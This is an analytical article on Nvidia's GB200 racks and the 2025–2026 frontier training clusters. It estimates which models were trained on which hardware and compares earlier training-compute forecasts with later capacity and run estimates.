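Meta's Prometheus probably has few or no GB200 racks. Epoch AI estimates that it uses B300s, based on the chips available at the time rather than any statement by Meta. The site grew from about 87,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025 to 419,000 by January 2026. According to Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*, Meta links purpose-built halls, weatherproof tents and rented space nearby into one training cluster.

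### Was the rack behind the frontier clusters of 2025?

A site built on Blackwell racks was the largest in Epoch AI's data for about ten weeks of 2025. Colossus 1, then made up entirely of H100s and H200s, was the largest until late June. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which the company built up for Anthropic with its own Trainium2 chips, then took the lead. Fairwater Atlanta, the Blackwell site, passed it on 14 October and lost the lead on 23 December.

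The record depends on estimated starting dates, and New Carlisle's are harder to observe because the buildings have no external cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* assumes that the first seven buildings were running by late June 2025 because their roofs had been finished for over five months. Cleanview's report that Amazon completed the first 500 megawatts in June supports this assumption. So does an October statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were already running in Indiana. Each chip is equivalent to roughly 0.6 of an H100, so 500,000 of them give Epoch AI's figure of 300,000 H100-equivalents.

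SemiAnalysis ranked the sites differently, using a stricter standard than Epoch AI's. In a September 2025 article excerpted in OODA Loop's *xAI's Colossus 2*, it called Colossus 1 the largest fully operational cluster working as a single system, excluding Google's. Amazon announced only the following month that its 500,000-chip cluster was in use, according to Constellation Research's *AWS fires up Project Rainier, Trainium2 cluster for Anthropic* (2025), which adds that Anthropic was training its Claude models on it. By either standard, the largest system in September 2025 was not a GB200 cluster.

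Google is hard to place in a ranking of single sites. It uses its own chips (TPUs), and SemiAnalysis excluded it because it trains models across several data centres at once. Its largest site had about 210,000 H100-equivalents in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's mid-2026 figures, but this is a poor guide to the size of its training runs.

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates in thousands of H100-equivalents. A dash means that Epoch AI lists no computing capacity for the site at that date.

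| Site | Chips | Late September 2025 | End of 2025 | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Trainium2 | 300 | 471 | 818 (October 2026) |
| Fairwater Atlanta | GB200, perhaps some GB300 | – | 388 | 769 (June 2026) |
| Colossus 2 | GB200, then GB300 | – | 278 | 1,112 (June 2026) |
| Colossus 1 | mostly H100 and H200 | 209 | 276 | 276 (June 2026) |
| Abilene | GB200, then B300 | 127 | 255 | 1,019 (November 2026) |
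| Prometheus | B300 (inferred) | – | 87 | 536 (August 2026) |

The GB200 clusters came online at almost the same time. In late September, the only GB200 capacity at these sites was Abilene's first building and the small addition to Colossus 1. Three months later, Fairwater Atlanta, Colossus 2 and Abilene together had over 900,000 H100-equivalents. By then the rack was central to computing at OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, but there is no sign that it was at Google or Anthropic.

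If all of Fairwater's chips were GB200s, these three sites and Colossus 1 had about 395,000 GPUs in GB200 racks. The other 1.2 million or so original Blackwell GPUs that Nvidia had sold by October went into eight-GPU servers, smaller sites and sites the dataset doesn't cover, or had not yet been installed.

### Models released before the clusters were ready

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, before Nvidia's Taiwanese suppliers had begun shipping racks, so OpenAI cannot have trained the model on a large GB200 cluster.

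xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Epoch AI dates the arrival of GB200s at Colossus 1 to 22 July. They may have been running a little earlier, but even with all 30,000 in use, the older GPUs would have supplied nearly three-quarters of the site's capacity. Grok 4 is therefore almost certainly a product of H100s and H200s.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, was probably trained mostly on older chips, though Blackwell GPUs may have contributed. Oracle delivered the first racks to Abilene in June. In a July statement quoted by the American Public Power Association, OpenAI said it had "recently" begun "early training and inference workloads" there. Abilene therefore had too little time to do much more than some late-stage training for GPT-5. However, Microsoft had tens of thousands of Blackwell GPUs by May 2025, and OpenAI probably had access to some of them. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Goodyear*, for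 example, describes an Arizona site with both H100s and Blackwell GPUs and lists OpenAI as a likely user.

OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone can download, came out in the same week as GPT-5. Nvidia says OpenAI trained them on H100s, and it promoted the GB200 rack as the best system for serving them, at 1.5 million tokens per second. A company can move a finished model to new racks within weeks, but a training run takes months and uses the hardware available when it starts. GB200 racks were therefore likely to be used for serving before they were used for training.

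### The first models trained on the rack

Nvidia and OpenAI have published most of the evidence on later models. Both have a commercial interest in presenting the rack as essential, and they rarely say which stage of training ran on which machines.

Nvidia says OpenAI trained and deployed GPT-5.2 on infrastructure "including NVIDIA Hopper and GB200 NVL72 systems". This wording leaves open how the work was split between them. OpenAI could have pre-trained the model on Hopper chips and used the GB200 racks only for reinforcement learning and serving, or it could have done part of the pre-training on GB200s.

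Nvidia makes a stronger claim about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, saying that OpenAI trained and served it "entirely" on GB200 NVL72. According to Neowin's *OpenAI debuts GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI said it designed the model for these racks, trained it with them and served it on them, which doesn't exclude other hardware. The model combines the abilities of GPT-5.2 and an earlier coding version of GPT-5.2. If OpenAI started from the same pre-trained model as those two, "entirely" may apply only to the training after pre-training.

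GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, is the first of these models that OpenAI has tied to a named site. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) says that the model was trained at Abilene and that the site runs GB200 systems. Six days earlier, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) had said that the model was trained and served on GB200 and GB300 racks.

The two statements are compatible. On 22 April, the day before the release, Oracle said that 200 megawatts were operational at Abilene, which matches the two GB200 buildings. The training there must therefore have run on GB200s, at most about 100,000 of them. The GB300s would have served the model or done some of the training elsewhere. Serving is the simpler explanation, since Microsoft had already opened a cluster of 4,608 GB300 GPUs for OpenAI, primarily for inference (Buck, *Microsoft Azure Unveils World's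 First NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Supercomputing Cluster for OpenAI*).

When GPT-5.5 launched, Nvidia also announced that it and OpenAI had brought up the first cluster of 100,000 GPUs in GB200 racks, or about 1,400 racks. Nvidia said the cluster had completed several large training runs and set a new standard for reliability, but gave no failure rates. Nvidia did not name the site, but it called GPT-5.5 the product of that infrastructure, which suggests the site is Abilene.

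If the cluster was at Abilene, it may not have been the first of its size. By Epoch AI's dates, Abilene reached 100,000 GPUs in late December 2025, two months after xAI had 110,000 running at Colossus 2. Abilene could still have been first if those dates are off by two months, or if xAI did not initially connect all of its GPUs into one working cluster.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, called it "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs", according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). This implies that GPT-5.5's run used 100,000 or fewer, which fits Abilene's size at the time. Huang gave the hardware as "~100K+ Nvidia Grace Blackwell NVLink72". PC Gamer took this to mean racks, but 100,000 racks would contain 7.2 million GPUs, more than twice the number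 of Blackwell GPUs Nvidia had shipped by October 2025.

"Grace Blackwell" covers both the GB200 and the GB300, and neither Huang nor Brockman specified which. Abilene's two GB200 buildings contain almost exactly 100,000 GPUs, some of which OpenAI would probably hold in reserve to replace faulty ones. A larger run there would have needed some of the newer racks, which began operating in May or June 2026. Fairwater Atlanta may have had enough GB200s for the whole run. Huang also mentioned plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online, about the number that Epoch AI estimates for all eight Abilene buildings. This is weak evidence that the run took place at Abilene and therefore used a mix of GB200s and GB300s.

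## Forecasts of training compute, before and after the rack arrived

Forecasters measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of FLOP it uses:

training compute = number of GPUs × peak FLOP/s per GPU × utilisation × seconds

Each GB200 GPU has a dense BF16 peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. For example, 100,000 of them running at 40% utilisation for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) would perform about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and 400,000 would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁷. These figures illustrate the formula and are not estimates for any particular model.

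For a mixture-of-experts model, 40% utilization is a little optimistic in BF16. At the highest speeds Nvidia has published for DeepSeek-V3 on the GB200, 100,000 GPUs would perform about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in BF16 over the same 100 days, or 1.1 × 10²⁷ in FP8. The length of the run matters just as much, and companies seldom disclose it.

### Forecasts from 2024 and early 2025

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times its figure for GPT-4 and would continue the roughly fourfold annual growth it had measured. The study estimated the largest run that each of several limits would allow.

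| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus (1 to 5 gigawatts) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across linked sites (2 to 45 gigawatts) | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Unavoidable delays in each training step | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Power was the tightest limit. Epoch AI expected American data centres to grow from about 40 gigawatts to 90 by 2030, with 60 going to uses other than AI. The largest AI company might control a third of the remaining 30 gigawatts and devote 80% of its share to one run. That would give the run about 8 gigawatts, more than the roughly 6 needed for 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

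Chips were the next constraint, because of shortages of fast memory and the advanced packaging that also held up Blackwell that year. Epoch AI counted in H100s rather than modeling Blackwell, and assumed that chips would keep improving at their historical rate, developers would switch to 8-bit training, and training runs would get longer.

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, fitted a trend to the leading systems of 2019 to early 2025. The systems' peak 16-bit speed grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months, as the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. If that continued, the leading system in 2030 would have two million chips, a peak of 2 × 10²² FLOP/s, a hardware cost of $200 billion and a power demand of 9 gigawatts. The data end in March 2025 with xAI's Colossus, a Hopper system, in the lead, so the forecast includes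 Blackwell only as the next expected step in chip speed.

The AI 2027 project published a scenario of very rapid AI progress in April 2025. In its compute supplement, *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) assumed that the standard chip of 2025 and 2026 would be a Blackwell GPU with a 16-bit peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. He expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow from 10 million H100-equivalents to 100 million by the end of 2027.

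For a run from July 2025 to February 2026, Dean then multiplied the stock of 18 million H100-equivalents by the leading company's share (9%) and by the part of that share used for training (40%), which gives about 650,000. Running these at 30% utilisation for eight months gives his forecast of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The calculation uses only peak speeds, so the 72-GPU NVLink domain does not affect it.

A simpler method is to count the chips at the largest sites, including those still under construction. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on roughly 24,000 A100s (the generation before the H100), with a combined BF16 peak of about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. A cluster of 100,000 H100s in 2024 had about 10²⁰ FLOP/s, and 400,000 Blackwell GPUs at Abilene in 2026 would have 10²¹. That is growth of about 12 times every two years. The tenfold increase in the last step comes from using four times as many chips, each 2.5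 times as fast.

### What 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take on this rack

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in BF16, at 40% utilisation over 100 days, would need about 320,000 GB200 racks, or 23 million GPUs. At about 135 kilowatts each, the racks would draw 43 gigawatts, roughly the combined capacity of all American data centres in 2024.

FP8 doubles the peak speed, and a 300-day run triples the time available. Together they cut the requirement to about 54,000 racks, which would contain 3.9 million GPUs and draw about 7 gigawatts. Nvidia had still shipped fewer Blackwell GPUs than that to all its customers by October 2025. At $3.9 million per rack with networking and storage, the racks would cost about $210 billion. The calculation assumes 40% utilisation in FP8, but the best published result for DeepSeek-V3 on the GB200 is 26%. At 26%, the run would need about 82,000 racks.

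The forecasts for 2030 therefore rely on later chips. Pilz and colleagues projected a system of two million chips with a combined peak of 2 × 10²² FLOP/s, which would require each chip to be four times as fast as a GB200 GPU. Such a system could complete a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in about 290 days in 16-bit at 40% utilisation. Based on a rough comparison on one model, Vera Rubin seems to be about 2.5 times as fast as the GB200 in training, close to the factor of 2.4 that Dean had predicted. The generation or two after Rubin would then have to be another 1.6 times as fast.

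Epoch AI's forecast depends more on energy efficiency, which Epoch AI expected to improve fourfold between the H100 and 2030. The GB200 already performs a little over twice as many operations per watt as the H100.

### Chips arrived faster than large training runs

Dean's forecast is the easiest to check because it gives figures for specific dates. The later estimates in the table come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) and other data. The 2026 figure is an extrapolation.

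| Quantity | Forecast, April 2025 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 18 million | 20 million sold, 12 to 16 million running |
| Leading company's average capacity in 2025 | 1 million | OpenAI: 0.4 million at the start, 1.7 million at the end |
| World stock, end of 2026 | 40 million | about 50 million sold, if additions grow 2.5-fold |
| Largest run finished by May 2025 (FLOP) | 10²⁷ | none known above 5 × 10²⁶ |
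| Largest run finished by February 2026 (FLOP) | 4 × 10²⁷ | no published estimate near this |

The supply of chips has matched or exceeded the forecast, but the known training runs have fallen short of it. According to Epoch AI, training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six. The largest run it has estimated is Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 25 times the training compute of GPT-4, which came out 28 months earlier, so compute grew about fourfold a year between the two, at the bottom of Epoch's range.

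xAI did not need the GB200 to reach this total. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit, the 200,000 H100s and H200s at Colossus 1 could have performed 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten weeks.

If the training compute record had kept growing at four to five times a year after Grok 4, it would have reached roughly 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026. Developers now disclose too little to tell whether any run reached that level, so Epoch AI has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025.

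### Why GPT-5 used less compute, and what happened with GPT-6

Each generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. If GPT-5 had followed that pattern, it would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training alone, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Instead, OpenAI probably used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released six months earlier.

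Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease to a change in training methods. Developers had usually spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training, the later stages that refine a model's behaviour. Around September 2024, they found that new post-training methods for reasoning could give the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, this would cut a model's pre-training cost from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training would still cost $2 million.

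Epoch AI argues that OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because that would have taken more experiments, more specialised data and more time, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors to release something soon. Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst, told Transformer that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic, and saw this as a disaster. On this account, GPT-5 would have been a small training run even if the GB200 had arrived on time.

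Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary. By one estimate it cites, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match it after eight months, and further increases would then raise total training compute substantially. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

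That prediction was very probably right. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI described Astra's training run as its largest ever, with more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. "Largest" could refer to the number of GPUs rather than total FLOP, but the comparison with GPT-4.5 doesn't depend on that. Dean put OpenAI's biggest pre-training run of 2024 at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, on 100,000 H100s for four months. At the same utilisation, 100,000 Blackwell GPUs would pass that total in under seven weeks.

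The Texas site must be Abilene, since Epoch AI lists no other Stargate site in the state with chips running by then. So the run probably used both GB200s and GB300s.

OpenAI has not published a FLOP total for Astra. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman declined to discuss the model's size or architecture. A given number of GPUs could produce a wide range of totals. A 100-day BF16 run on 100,000 GPUs, as in the first example above, would reach only about a third of the 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP that the trend implies. A 200-day run in FP8, at the best published GB200 speed for DeepSeek-V3, would reach about 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

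### Growth in capacity, and the expected plateau

In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the record for computing capacity at a single site had grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. The estimate rests on only ten observations. When Epoch AI varied their sizes and dates to reflect the uncertainty in each, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. Two of the ten observations were for Meta's Prometheus, whose capacity Epoch AI has since revised sharply downward. But growth was also fast between Colossus 1, which had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and Colossus 2, which had 1.1 million in June 2026. That increase implies nearly fourfold growth a year.

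Epoch AI expects no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. QTS Cedar Rapids and Meta's Hyperion, each with about 3.5 million H100-equivalents or more, should then bring the record for the largest site back to its trend around the end of that year.

If sites stopped getting larger, training runs could still grow for a while, but they would have less room to do so. Growth of four to five times a year from Grok 4 would bring the largest run to between 1.5 × 10²⁸ and 2.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2027. If xAI used all of the roughly 440,000 Blackwell GPUs at Colossus 2 for 300 days, in FP8 and at 40% utilisation, it would reach 2.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A run at a single site could therefore stay on the trend only if it were very long and achieved higher FP8 utilisation than Nvidia has published for DeepSeek-V3.

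Developers could also train one model across several sites. Epoch AI's 2024 study found that the connections between data centres were unlikely to be a major obstacle, and cited reports that Google had trained Gemini Ultra this way. Two years later, Epoch AI still described training across several campuses as uncommon.

Worldwide growth has been slower than growth at the largest site. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, compared with roughly six times in 2023, when H100 sales took off. It also found some signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant. Epoch AI suggested they might reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had recognised no revenue from Rubin by the end of its July quarter. Nvidia's $20 billion of Rubin revenue in the following quarter fits that explanation.

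### Why more capacity need not mean larger runs

Most of the world's AI chips either belong to companies that don't train frontier models or do other work at companies that do. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI capacity at the end of 2025. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories at Google and Meta probably used less than half. Recommendation systems, smaller developers and other kinds of AI model account for much of the rest.

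A single training run uses only part of a developer's computing capacity. A run on 100,000 GB200 GPUs, equivalent to 250,000 H100s, would use about 15% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI had assumed that a company could devote as much as 80% of its capacity to one run.

Forecasters seem to have underestimated how much compute experiments use. Dean assumed that OpenAI used 40% of its 2024 compute for training runs and 4% for research experiments. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes from media reports that most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments. The two sources may define training and experiments differently, but a gap this large would explain much of why Dean apparently overestimated the size of training runs despite being right about the supply of chips.

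Paying customers also compete for the same racks. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and GPU rental prices rose by about 30% early in the year. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks) had grown 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. The inference measure includes memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. The GB200 and GB300 racks improved most on older servers in memory and communication, although Google's newer chips probably contributed to the growth too.

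For now, the leading developers can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its computing capacity. OpenAI's capacity grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's grew about threefold. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the total and it continued to grow threefold a year while theirs grew fourfold, they would have 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. After that, their growth would depend on how fast the whole industry could expand. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining fourfold growth would then require spending on AI infrastructure to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion.

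### Did the rack change the trend?

The GB200 seems to have kept training capacity growing at about its earlier rate. Its GPU is 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at the same precision, and the first large GB200 sites opened about two years after the H100 became widespread. This equals growth of 1.6 times a year, the same rate that Pilz and colleagues had measured before the rack shipped. The step from the A100 to the H100 was larger, at a little over three times. Growth in worldwide additions sped up when the H100 arrived, but did not jump similarly with the GB200.

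Keeping to the trend still required a new chip, because power was scarce. Abilene's first two buildings have about 200 megawatts, enough for about 120,000 H100s at Epoch AI's figure of 1.7 kilowatts each. With GB200s, they provide the equivalent of 250,000 H100s, for which OpenAI would otherwise have needed about twice the power. Amazon's record-setting New Carlisle site used Trainium2 chips, so the GB200 was not the only way to keep to the trend.

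The rack's delays affected when computing capacity arrived. If capacity grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, a three-month delay leaves it about 20% lower than it would have been, and a six-month delay about 37% lower. The actual loss was probably smaller, because Nvidia kept selling Hopper chips during the delays. Much of the missing capacity then arrived at once, at the end of 2025.

The new hardware may also have delayed large models. Stratechery's interviewer suggested to Brockman that a difficult start with Nvidia's systems had made it harder to release very large models on time, but that the systems were working now. Brockman answered "Yes, yes", but he may have been agreeing only that the systems were now working.
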